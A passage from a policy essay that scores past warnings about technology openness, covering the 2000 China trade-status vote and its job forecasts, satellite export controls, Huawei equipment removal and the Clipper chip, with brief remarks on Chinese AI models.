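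The response can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might support only further research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. The formula supports the same approach, since cheap measures have low thresholds. If monitoring costs 1 and would prevent a tenth of a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right.

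### When the loss has no limit or nobody knows the probability

With C at 20 and e at 0.5, raising L from 1,000 to 1 million lowers the action threshold from 4% to 0.004%. As L grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, until any probability at all is enough to justify acting. Nobody can tell a 0.004% chance from a 0.001% chance for an event that has never happened, so in practice the decision would depend on whether somebody could imagine a catastrophe. Somebody usually can for either choice. For example, withholding a biological result might delay the vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. If both options carry an unlimited loss, the formula gives no answer, which is the problem Sunstein raised.

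Hopster's requirement of a realistic possibility rules out some of these cases. Another test is whether the restriction would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe, because a terrible outcome is a reason to restrict only to that extent. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution accumulates and a disaster may end all welfare. If the chance of disaster rises steeply with pollution, society should pollute less. If pollution doesn't affect the chance, the prospect of disaster is a reason to pollute more, because there is less future to save for.

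When nobody can estimate p, one proposal is to ignore it and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. With the figures used earlier, the worst outcome under openness is a loss of 1,000. Under a restriction that prevents half the harm, it is 520, so maximin selects the restriction. But maximin also selects a restriction that prevents only a twentieth of the harm, because its worst outcome is 970, and it does so whether the chance of harm is 40% or one in a billion. Gardiner's core principle is a form of maximin limited to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up by playing safe, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Most disputes over openness fail the second condition, because most experts favoured openness for the benefits that playing safe would give up.

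It is often more useful to work out the threshold first and then ask whether p is likely to be above or below it. An official who cannot say whether the chance of harm is 1% or 10% can still reject a restriction whose threshold is 40%. If the threshold is 4%, it falls between the two estimates and the choice is harder. An official who must decide at once and finds both estimates equally plausible can use their average, 5.5%, and restrict. If there is time, the official should first find out what it would take to learn which estimate is nearer the truth.

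## Were the opponents of permanent trade status for China right?

In 2000 the US Congress had to decide on a bill to give China *permanent normal trade relations* (PNTR). Since 1980 Chinese goods had entered the United States at the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. But under the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, the president had to renew this status every year, and Congress could vote to block the renewal. If it had ever done so, tariffs on many Chinese goods would have jumped to rates that mostly dated from 1930. The bill ended the annual vote and left the tariffs unchanged.

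Congress voted in 2000 on whether to give China permanent trade status, though people often remember it as a vote on whether China would join the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Clinton administration had already agreed terms with Beijing in November 1999. Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative, explained in *USTR Barshefsky April 6 on Permanent Trade Status for China* (2000) that China would join, and would keep its access to the American market, however Congress voted. A no vote would have risked losing the United States some of the concessions that China was about to make to other members. The House passed the bill 237 to 197 in May, and the Senate passed it 83 to 15 in September. China joined the WTO in December 2001.

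The consensus for openness was very broad among senior officials. In *China's WTO Accession and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2000), Barshefsky listed as supporters every living former secretary of state, former presidents of both parties and 47 governors. The public was less keen. Robert Scott, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close ties to labour unions, noted in *China PNTR* (2000) that two-thirds of Americans wanted China to improve human rights and religious freedom before it joined the WTO.

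### Clinton's case and its hedges

President Clinton made the main argument for the bill in March 2000, in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. He called the deal, in economic terms, "the equivalent of a one-way street". China would cut many of its tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States would only maintain China's existing access to its market. American companies could "export products without exporting jobs", and new safeguards would protect them against surges of Chinese imports. If Congress refused, he said, European and Asian competitors would take the business.

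The political argument for permanent trade status was that the Communist Party controlled people partly by being their employer and landlord. As state firms shrank, the party would lose that power, and people who had gained economic freedom would "demand a greater say". Clinton joked that Beijing's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

Clinton also hedged, saying that WTO membership would not "create a free society in China overnight" or guarantee that China followed the rules. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." He did commit to the claim that China would move further in the right direction with membership than without it. Nobody can observe how China would have developed outside the WTO, so later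 events can cast doubt on this claim but cannot refute it.

Clinton accepted much of what the security critics said about the threat. In the speech, he said their fears for Taiwan and their complaint that China spread dangerous weapons were valid. But he thought rejecting China would strengthen the hardliners in Beijing. The dispute was therefore mainly about the openness claim and the remedy.

### What the opponents predicted

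Some opponents expected the bill to eliminate jobs, some thought passing it would mean abandoning Chinese dissidents, and some feared it would strengthen a military rival. Only the last group were security-minded dissenters, though one person could hold all three views.

The human rights case against permanent trade status depended on leverage. In the Wilson Center's *Permanent Trading Privileges for China*, a collection of views from both sides in 2000, Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader in the House, argued that Beijing paid attention to the annual vote and that ending it "surrenders all leverage". The people with the most direct knowledge of Chinese repression were split. Clinton quoted support for permanent status from Martin Lee, who led Hong Kong's Democratic Party, and from Ren Wanding, a dissident whom Beijing had repeatedly imprisoned. Neither stood to profit from exports, so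 their support was better evidence than an exporter's.

The leverage was also weaker than Gephardt suggested. In 1999 the House voted 260 to 170 against ending China's trade status, as Lincicome (2020) points out in *Testing the “China Shock”*, a defence of the bill for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Beijing had little reason to make concessions to avoid something Congress was so unlikely to do.

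Dimon Liu, a human rights activist, gave the clearest military warning in the collection. Liu said Beijing "currently lacks the capital needed" to carry out its threats to invade Taiwan, and that PNTR would supply the capital and advanced technology. Robert Kagan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Senate Finance Committee that reassuring Americans about China would leave them unprepared for problems later.

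### Two job forecasts from one model

*Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) was the official economic forecast, produced by the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency. Commission staff simulated the tariff cuts that China had offered that April and estimated that they would raise American exports to China by 10.1% ($2.7 billion) and imports from China by 6.9% ($4.4 billion). The effect on the whole economy would be "positive, but minor". The bilateral trade deficit would grow, but better balances with other countries would offset the increase. The staff expected losses in footwear, clothing and other light manufacturing.

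In February 2000, Scott's *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal* used the same percentages to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. The commission had estimated a one-time rise in the level of trade, but Scott treated it as annual growth. Over 11 years, imports growing at 6.9% a year would rise from $81 billion to about $169 billion, and exports growing at 10.1% would rise from $13 billion to about $37 billion, leaving a deficit of $131 billion in 2010. Scott assumed that each additional billion dollars of deficit would eliminate 13,000 jobs, and predicted a loss of 817,000. In May, the Economic Policy Institute's *China and the States* repeated the exercise industry by industry and predicted a loss of 872,091 jobs, 742,201 of them in manufacturing.

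Critics attacked the method at once. The Cato Institute's *Economic Policy Institute Publishes Flawed China Job Loss Estimates* objected that an imported toy or shoe does not always replace an American one. EPI replied that its forecast was conservative because it projected that imports from China would rise 98% over the next 11 years, after rising 202% in the previous seven. The earlier rise was a good reason to expect rapid growth in imports, but it did not show that the bill would cause that growth. If Chinese imports were going to double anyway, most of the jobs would have been lost even if Congress had rejected the bill.

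The deficit in goods was about $273 billion by 2010, far above Scott's figure even after adjusting for inflation. EPI was therefore closer than the White House, whose adviser Kenneth Lieberthal, quoted by Scott, had said that "over time clearly it will shrink". EPI was closer partly by luck, because its estimate came from compounding a one-time effect.

### What economists found later

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. They divide the United States into commuting zones, areas in which most people live and work. They then compare changes in employment between zones that began with many jobs in industries where Chinese imports later surged, such as furniture, and zones that began with few. To separate the effects of China's growing capacity from those of changes in American demand, they look at how fast other rich countries'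 imports of the same Chinese goods grew.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that import competition lowered the share of the population employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, or 55% of the observed decline. The surge in imports levelled off in 2010, but the harm to jobs and incomes in the exposed areas persisted in 2019.

With Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, the three had earlier estimated total losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, counting suppliers and local businesses as well as factories. Advocates of tariffs such as the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2026) still use this range. Lincicome reports that Autor called 2 million an upper bound, and cites much lower estimates, including a net loss of 300,000 by the economist Brad DeLong. The estimates differ partly because comparing places can miss benefits that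 reach all of them, such as cheaper parts and higher exports.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the 2000 vote, because China was also reforming its economy and joining the WTO. Pierce and Schott (2016) came closer by measuring how much the tariff on each industry's products would have risen if Congress had refused to renew China's status. Ending the annual vote removed the threat of that increase, which was large for some industries and almost zero for others. The industries that had faced the largest potential increases then lost more jobs and saw more imports from China. There was no similar pattern in the European Union, where policy had not changed. American manufacturing employment had stayed near 18 million from 1965 to 2000, then fell by 18% between March 2001 and March 2007.

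Ending the annual vote on China's trade status could close American factories even though Congress was unlikely to revoke that status. Lincicome cites an estimate that the chance of revocation averaged 5.5% a year from 1990 to 2001 and was only 1.4% in 2001. Such a risk matters little to a shop ordering one shipment of chairs, but a new factory takes years to repay its cost. At 5.5% a year, the chance of at least one revocation in ten years is 43%, and at 1.4% it is 13%. A cautious firm might have waited for the annual vote to end before it built. But if the chance had already fallen to 1.4% before the bill took effect, the bill should have made only a modest difference, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect that Pierce and Schott found.

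Lincicome also cites Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who attribute about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005 to reduced uncertainty over trade policy. American imports from China rose from about $100 billion to $243 billion in those years, so a third of the increase is about $48 billion. The trade commission's staff had expected $4.4 billion from the tariff cuts. Their model could not represent the end of the annual vote, because American tariffs did not change.

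If the vote also caused a third of the 2.0 to 2.4 million job losses, that would be around 700,000 to 800,000 jobs. This is only a rough guess, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different methods.

Consumers gained from the same imports. Lincicome cites an estimate by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager that lower prices between 2000 and 2007 were worth more than $202 billion to consumers, or about $101,000 for each job lost. The total comes to roughly $670 for each of 300 million Americans. Lincicome is right that critics often leave these gains out, but a furniture worker who lost a career got the same cheaper goods as everyone else and little other benefit. The Coalition for a Prosperous America calls the price effects modest.

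It is also uncertain how many of the jobs would have survived without Chinese imports. Philip Levy, an economist in the George W. Bush administration, heard two cases in which American producers asked for protection from Chinese goods. In both, importers showed that they would switch to suppliers in countries such as Vietnam, India or Brazil. In one, moving the factory would take about three weeks. Trade figures partly support this account. Between 1990 and 2017, China's share of American manufactured imports rose from 3.6% to 26.4%, while the share of the whole Pacific Rim stayed at about 47%. But total imports were growing, so imports from the Pacific Rim could still displace American production even though the region's share was constant.

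Recent work has not settled the dispute. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) published an estimate that the shock explains about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment, well below the 55% in the 2021 paper. A new study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, reported by Michigan Public (2025), tracks places and people separately. Employment in the exposed places recovered after 2010, but mostly because newcomers took service jobs, and few of the former factory workers shared in the recovery. *The myth of the China shock*, an August 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, objected that manufacturing's share of American jobs had been falling steadily since the 1950s, with no obvious break in 2000 or 2001. That is compatible with Pierce and Schott's figures. The share fell for decades because other sectors grew while the number of factory jobs held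 steady, and after 2000 the number of factory jobs fell too.

### China's politics and armed forces

China did not become a democracy, and its government censors the internet far more effectively than Clinton expected. Even defenders of the bill concede most of this. Lincicome writes of China's "unfortunate turn toward illiberalism and imperialism" and calls its recent military actions concerning.

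It is much harder to say how much the vote added to China's military strength. The trade commission's staff estimated that the tariff cuts China offered in 1999 would make its economy 4% larger. If Beijing spent a constant share of output on its armed forces, military spending would also have been 4% higher. The staff underestimated the growth in trade, so the true figure may be higher. But China's economy grew by more than 11% a year from 1990 to 1997, and at that rate a gain of 4% takes less than five months. Most of the gain would have come from joining the WTO, which Congress was not voting on. So Liu was right to expect a better-armed China, but the bill probably contributed only a little to it.

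People still argue over whether engagement, the broader American policy of drawing China into trade and diplomacy, failed. Thomas (2019), in *Matters of Record*, argues that the policy had many aims besides political change, including stability around Taiwan, limits on nuclear weapons and better access for American firms. In a speech in April 1999, Clinton acknowledged that China might spend much more of its wealth on military power. Thomas judges that engagement failed if the test was democracy, but partly succeeded in its other aims.

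Thomas shows that the policy did not depend on China becoming a democracy, but this is less helpful for judging the vote. Some of the successes Thomas lists, such as China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, came before the bill and cannot count in its favour. Thomas also thinks Clinton may have played up the hopeful arguments in March 2000 to persuade a sceptical Congress. If so, legislators heard a more confident forecast than the administration's own strategy papers supported.

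### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Made by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on the US economy will be positive but minor | Trade commission staff | Plausible for the country as a whole, badly wrong for the most exposed areas |
| The trade deficit with China will eventually shrink | Lieberthal | Wrong: by 2010 it was about four times its 1999 level |
| Firms can export products without exporting jobs | Clinton | Wrong for the industries that competed with Chinese imports |
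| Growing deficits will cost 817,000 to 872,091 jobs by 2010 | Scott and EPI | Right direction, unsound method, and most of the loss was probably not due to the vote |
| China will have a currency crisis and devalue | Scott | Wrong: Beijing held its currency steady until 2005 and then let it rise |
| China will not keep its trade promises | Gephardt and Scott | Partly right |
| Economic freedom will bring political demands that Beijing cannot contain | Clinton | Wrong so far, though hedged |
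| Trade will help to pay for a military threat to Taiwan | Liu | Right about the threat, mostly unproven about the bill |

The prediction about trade promises is the hardest to judge. Lincicome cites a count of 22 completed WTO disputes in which China moved towards greater market access in all but one. But *Why Did the US Pass China PNTR?*, published in May 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why many abuses never reached the WTO. Chinese officials pressured foreign firms through informal guidance, which left no written rule to challenge, and American firms feared punishment if they complained. If so, the disputes come from cases in which complaining was safe, and China's record in them is probably better than its overall record.

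### Were the critics right for reasons that few had given?

ITIF also claims that "virtually all the Senate opposition" concerned human rights in China rather than the risk that the deal would weaken American industry and technology. If so, most of the senators who voted no were right by accident, which gives little reason to trust them on the next trade deal.

ITIF's evidence is thin. It quotes four senators, all supporters of the bill, and does not tally opponents' speeches. Ernest Hollings, one of the 15 senators who voted no, had long campaigned against the loss of manufacturing jobs to imports. The Senate also debated an amendment by Fred Thompson to impose sanctions over Chinese weapons sales, and rejected it 65 to 32. So "virtually all" looks too strong, though human rights may well have been the most common objection.

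Outside the Senate, at least one group gave a reason that later research supports. EPI warned in May 2000 that American companies "clearly intend to greatly expand foreign direct investments in China" and would ship the output back to the United States. Pierce and Schott later found that more American importers and foreign-owned exporters in China entered US-China trade in the industries where the tariff threat had been largest. ITIF says that senators hardly discussed this possibility. One supporter, Kit Bond of Missouri, expected jobs at an air-conditioner compressor plant in the town of Ava to double and said the jobs would not go to China, but the plant's owner later opened three factories there.

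EPI described the mechanism in words but left it out of its calculation, so its published number rested on a different argument from its best insight. ITIF has a stronger case on technology. Few critics in 2000 seem to have predicted that China would challenge American leadership in advanced industries, although Liu, who was thinking of weapons, came close.

Forecasters who want to learn from these critics should credit them only for the parts of their argument that predicted what happened. Human rights groups deserve credit for doubting that trade would make China freer, and the Economic Policy Institute for seeing that factories would move there, but neither deserves much credit for foreseeing that China would become a technological rival.

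### Was there a better option?

Lincicome's main defence is that the alternatives were worse. If Congress had kept the annual vote when China joined the WTO, the United States would have kept importing Chinese goods while its competitors got the full benefits of China's membership. If Congress had raised tariffs, Chinese firms could have avoided them by finishing their goods in countries such as Malaysia. Keeping China out of the WTO would have meant opposing most of America's allies. Lincicome adds that officials could not have known that Chinese reforms would stall or reverse a decade later under different leaders, and that critics who expect such foresight are "applying an impossible standard".

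This is convincing about raising tariffs and about exclusion, but the annual vote is a closer case. The commission's staff valued the additional exports from China's tariff cuts at $2.7 billion, a small sum to put at risk. If the vote was holding back investment in Chinese factories, keeping it for a few more years would have given American towns longer to adjust. But consumers would have waited longer for cheaper goods, and Congress would have needed to use the time well, which it is doubtful it would have done. Lincicome calls the existing programme for retraining workers who lost jobs to trade a notorious failure.

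Officials only needed to think the reversal reasonably likely to prepare for it, and even supporters of China's entry gave them reason to think so. In a brief from the time, the Institute for International Economics, a think tank that favoured entry, described the reformers in charge of Chinese policy as "a very thin crowd" and the consensus behind them as tenuous, though growing stronger. Congress could have responded by passing the bill and also paying for better help for displaced workers, and for officials to bring trade cases without waiting for frightened companies to complain.

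Congress can still repeal China's permanent status, and in February 2026 the trade commission began to study the effects of doing so, according to Caixin Global's *US Weighs Cost of Stripping China's Permanent Normal Trade Status* (2026). But repeal now would not restore the position of 2000. Hogan, McKibbin and Noland (2024), in *Economic implications of revoking China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status*, estimate that it would raise inflation, reduce output and damage American industry, because so many firms have since come to depend on Chinese parts. The bill therefore gave up some of the value of being able to reverse course, which the annual vote had preserved, and the commission's forecast did not account for that loss.

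### What people could have checked in 2000

The most useful check would have been a list of the industries and towns that the annual vote was protecting. Pierce and Schott later measured exposure with tariff schedules that were already public in 1999, and a staff economist could have combined those schedules with the government's published data on employment by industry and county before the vote on permanent status. The list would have shown where the jobs at risk were, though not how many there were. The White House published reports on all 50 states, but EPI complained that they ignored imports.

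Legislators could also have asked what the commission's model left out. Its staff acknowledged that they could not quantify most of China's non-tariff barriers. They also made clear that American tariffs would stay the same, so legislators should have asked why business cared so much about making the status permanent. Scott reported that companies planned to spend at least $14 million on lobbying for the deal. The companies may have wanted only to sell more in China, but they could have been asked in a confidential survey whether they would also build factories there after the vote.

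China's promises were easy to test one at a time. Scott cited a January 2000 news report in which Long Yongtu, China's chief trade negotiator, said that Beijing had conceded only "a theoretical opportunity" for grain exports, while American officials were telling Congress to expect large and growing quotas for wheat. Congress could have asked Beijing to confirm in writing which account was correct, and treated an evasive answer as a warning about the other promises.

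Clinton's framing made the political forecast harder to check. He said that China's crackdown on the internet "just proves how real these changes are", but he could presumably have cited a relaxation as proof too. A senator could have asked him to name something that should happen by 2005 if trade was loosening the party's control and would be unlikely otherwise, such as cities letting independent candidates stand for election.

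## What happened when technology trade with China was restricted?

Supporters of restriction lost the vote on China's trade status in 2000, but they won two disputes over particular technologies. In 1998 Congress voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and two decades later the US government ordered American carriers to remove network equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Both decisions left evidence of what restriction cost, which would not exist if supporters of openness had won.

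### Three failed launches

American satellite makers used Chinese rockets in the 1990s because American ones were scarce. As Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues explain in *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), Washington had stopped ordering rockets because it expected the space shuttle to replace them. An American launch came to cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one.

Chinese rockets then failed in 1992 and 1995 while launching satellites built by Hughes, and in 1996 while launching one built by Loral. After the 1996 crash, insurers wanted outsiders to confirm the cause before they covered more launches, so engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms reviewed the Chinese investigation. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the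 affair. Loral said the review had only confirmed what the Chinese already knew. But Johnston and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the case against the companies, write that the review pointed to a different fault in the guidance system, which the Chinese then confirmed and corrected.

*U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), the report of a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, found that Loral and Hughes had given China technical help without the State Department licences they knew they needed. The report called it "almost certain" that their advice had improved China's rockets, and said that the same knowledge could make its missiles more reliable. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million.

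The evidence about the rockets is fairly good. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that 25 of 28 American satellites launched on Chinese rockets had reached orbit. China reported 28 successful launches in a row between late 1996 and 2003, which would have had about a 4% chance if launches had kept failing at the rate in Spratt's figures. The rockets had very probably improved, though China's engineers had strong reasons of their own to fix them.

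The evidence about missiles is weaker. In Spratt's summary, the missiles might have become more reliable, but did not gain range, payload or accuracy. Johnston and colleagues found no published evidence that the accident reviews had led to the missile improvements the committee described, though they allowed that some evidence might be classified. They thought China benefited most from an example of rigorous fault analysis. The committee's chapter on Loral, *Satellite Launches in the PRC* (1999), likewise identified exposure to Western diagnostic methods as the greatest technical concern.

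### Satellites on the munitions list

In 1998, before the Cox Committee had finished its work, Congress passed a law that moved all satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list, starting in March 1999. According to Johnston and colleagues, it passed as a rider to a defence bill without committee hearings or floor debate. RCR Wireless reported that a State Department official later told Congress the department "neither sought nor welcomed" the change.

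The new law did not fit the companies' offence very well. They had already needed a State Department licence to help with the rockets, so the problem was that the existing rule was not properly followed or enforced. The new law also covered sales to allies, who had nothing to do with the Chinese launches.

American satellite manufacturers soon reported heavy losses. An industry study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found that their share of the world market had fallen by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45%. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* gave a drop from 83% to 50% and estimated lost sales since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. The aerospace industry's trade association later claimed losses of $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*.

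The controls probably caused only part of this. The technology bubble burst at about the same time, and several American satellite ventures went bankrupt or cancelled their plans. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, adds that the industry's statistics count revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the sale, so much of the early fall in revenue came from orders placed before the new rules. American firms had also dominated the market before 1996, even though satellites were on the munitions list for most of that period. By 2013, with the controls still in force, their share had reached 69%, higher than before the 1999 change. The Space Review had predicted that America would lose its lead in experience within a generation, so people who warn against restrictions can raise false alarms too.

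But Hoffner's argument does not show that the controls were harmless. Orders respond faster than revenue, and between 1998 and 2000 orders for California's large communications satellites fell from 16 to 13 while orders for European ones rose from 6 to 16. The head of Intelsat, a US-based satellite operator, said it would pay slightly more for a foreign satellite to avoid the trouble. A government survey that Hoffner cites found $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 1% of the American space industry's revenue. Per year, that is roughly a third of the trade association's figure, and it seems a more plausible estimate of the damage. At least half of The Space Review's estimate consisted of Chinese orders, which any ban on sales to China would have blocked.

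### What the controls kept from China

European firms tried to turn the restrictions to their advantage. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they had no parts subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules that govern the munitions list. Customers could therefore launch them on Chinese rockets without asking Washington. (Foreign users of AI now have a similar motive to hedge. After Washington restricted foreign access to two leading American models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, suggested open-weight models as one form of insurance.)

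The satellites did contain controlled parts. According to SpaceNews, their maker, by then called Thales Alenia Space, said in 2013 that American suppliers had been mislabelling military-listed components as commercial ones since about 2000. The company had sold satellites and electronics to China as ITAR-free, so the controls had failed to stop some of the parts they covered from reaching China.

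The controls may have done more to keep American engineers away from Chinese rockets. China had no commercial satellite launches from 2000 until at least late 2003, so it lost income and contact with Western firms. But there were other barriers besides the munitions list. Launching an American satellite in China had required a presidential waiver since 1990, and separate sanctions over weapons proliferation had blocked satellite exports to China since September 2001. Meanwhile, China developed its own communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Nobody has shown how much the list slowed its progress.

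The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list put American firms at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security". In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% of them without conditions. The rules for monitoring launches were also poorly targeted. They required American firms to guard a specially made table in Russia after the satellite had been lifted off it, but did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a rocket engine.

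The departments wanted Congress to return the decision to the president, so they had an interest in criticising the law. But they still recommended keeping strict limits on China and on help with launch failures, because expertise passed on in conversation could be worth more than a captured satellite. Congress agreed to much of this. It let the president move many satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, a change that took effect in 2014, but kept the ban on exporting them to China, as Wolf (2014) noted in *Space Export Controls Update*.

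The claim about the threat holds up well, since China was seeking missile and space technology and used some of what it learned. The claim about openness is sound for rockets but unproven for missiles. The claim about the remedy fails for the blanket listing of satellites as arms, but not for supervised launches or a ban confined to China. Treating ordinary satellite sales to allies as arms exports looks like an overreaction even given what people knew in 1998, because the suspected harm had come from unlicensed advice about Chinese rockets.

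### The warning about Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012 the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Intelligence Committee published a report on their year-long inquiry into China's two largest makers of telecoms equipment. *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012) warned that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on Americans or to shut down critical systems in a war. Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to help if the state asked.

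Most of the published evidence concerned how the companies behaved during the inquiry. They supplied almost no internal documents and would not explain what the Communist Party committees inside them did. One said it could not release its documents without the Chinese government's approval. The report contained very little about the equipment itself. It mentioned that American companies had experienced "odd or alerting incidents" with the equipment, but described none of them. The committee did not attempt a full technical review because it said it lacked the expertise, and it put further evidence in a classified annex.

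The report also argued that testing could not prove the companies' products safe. Britain had set up a centre to inspect Huawei's products, but no known method can find every flaw that a clever insider has hidden in a complex system, and later updates can change a product that has passed. This is a fair technical point, and it meant that no test result could have cleared the companies. Officials therefore had to judge the danger largely from China's motives and secret evidence.

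The recommendations were milder than the warning. They called for excluding the equipment from government systems, but only "strongly encouraged" private carriers to look elsewhere. Many carriers still bought it, mostly small and rural ones that found it affordable and reliable enough, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Their choice made commercial sense, because a carrier kept all of the savings while most of the harm from spying or a wartime shutdown would fall on other people. Carriers could even spend money from an $8.3 billion government fund on the two companies' products until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped this in 2020, as TelecomLead reported in *FCC votes to finalize program to replace Huawei equipment in U.S networks*.

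Removing the equipment has been slow. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to reimburse carriers, but the FCC later estimated the cost at $4.98 billion (RCR Wireless, *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding*, 2024). The agency borrowed the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025 and repaid it in September 2026, partly with money from a radio spectrum auction (FCC, 2026). In June 2026, nearly 14 years after the warning, carriers had finished 53 of 126 projects (Broadband Breakfast, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress*, 2026).

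### Was the equipment misused?

The 2012 report did not document a case in which China had used Huawei or ZTE equipment to spy on Americans or disrupt a network. When the FCC approved the removal programme in 2021, it cited a "serious risk" that someone might manipulate the equipment in the future. The 2012 report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

The threat claim is still strong, because China had the ability and the motive. The openness claim is harder to judge. Rogers and Ruppersberger described constant intrusions from China into American companies, so for ordinary spying the equipment may have given China only one more way in. It would have mattered more in a war, when a supplier with access to its customers' networks might be able to shut them down.

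Whether the remedy was worthwhile depends greatly on when it came. Suppose that a wartime shutdown would cost $100 billion and that removing the equipment would prevent half of that loss. If removal costs $5 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability of a shutdown is above 10%. If barring subsidised purchases in 2012 would have cost $500 million and prevented the same loss, the threshold would have been 1%. These figures are invented, but the early measure would have been cheaper under almost any assumptions, since a carrier that never installs the equipment does not have to replace it. Ending the subsidy in 2012 would have been warranted caution even if nobody ever misused the equipment. Justifying the full removal programme requires a higher probability of harm or a larger loss.

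### Do Chinese AI models repeat the pattern?

In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the House chairmen wrote that the United States "has seen this movie before": a cheap foreign technology that works well enough spreads through the economy, and Washington understands the danger only when removing it has become expensive.

Even if the warnings about Huawei and ZTE and about DJI's drones both proved right, they do not show how often such warnings are right. If Congress heard four such warnings and two were right, the next might have about a 50% chance of being right. If it heard 40 and two were right, the chance would be about 5%. A list of only the correct warnings would look the same in both cases, but if a restriction is justified only when the chance is at least 10%, the next warning would justify one only in the first case.

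Some of the missing failures come from the satellite affair. Spratt recalled allegations that China had obtained American encryption technology from the wreckage of the 1996 crash, and that Motorola had helped China design a satellite dispenser that was a forerunner of a device for releasing several warheads from one missile. The committee's investigation found both unfounded. The satellite law also complicates the chairmen's lesson that Washington responds too late, because Congress responded quickly and the government then spent years undoing part of what Congress had done.

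It is also unclear in what sense the Huawei warning "proved right". Washington eventually agreed with it, but officials can agree with a warning about a danger that never materialises. The pattern of a cheap product that works well and spreads widely also fits harmless imports, such as Chinese televisions, as well as dangerous ones.

The Huawei case is better evidence that delay makes a technology harder to remove. Officials who think they may one day want a technology removed have good reason to discourage its use in sensitive places early, whether or not the threat turns out to be real. The comparison with AI is still loose. The chairmen say replacing an AI model can take months, compared with years for network equipment, but they think copies of a model will be much harder to trace.

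The harm would also occur differently. Rogers and Ruppersberger worried about suppliers who would keep access to a network through updates and maintenance. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to give the developer that access. The danger would have to come from what the model had learned in training, or from what other people did with it, and the history of telecoms equipment offers little evidence of how likely either is.

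## Were the officials who warned about strong encryption right?

In the disputes over satellites and telecoms equipment, American officials worried about what China could do with a technology. In the 1990s they had a similar worry about what criminals at home could do with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption can protect a bank transfer from a thief, but it can also prevent police who have a court order from listening to a drug dealer's phone call.

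A digital key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a government's computers to search even then. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

### Export limits and the Clipper chip

Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States. But US law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad, and they could rarely get one for keys longer than 40 bits. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that many manufacturers did not want to make two versions of a product and sold the weaker one everywhere. The export rules therefore also weakened the encryption that Americans used.

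In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary calls with a 56-bit key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as a substitute. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government helped win AT&T over by agreeing to buy a large number of Clipper phones at more than $1,000 each. Clipper offered customers an 80-bit key and products they could freely export, but the government could decrypt their calls.

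Every Clipper chip had a serial number and a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold one part of that key. At the start of a call, the phones agreed on a session key for that call alone. The chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the chip's secret key. The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, common to all Clipper chips. Police who recorded the call would open the block with the common key and read the serial number. They would then get the two parts of that chip's secret key from the agencies, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

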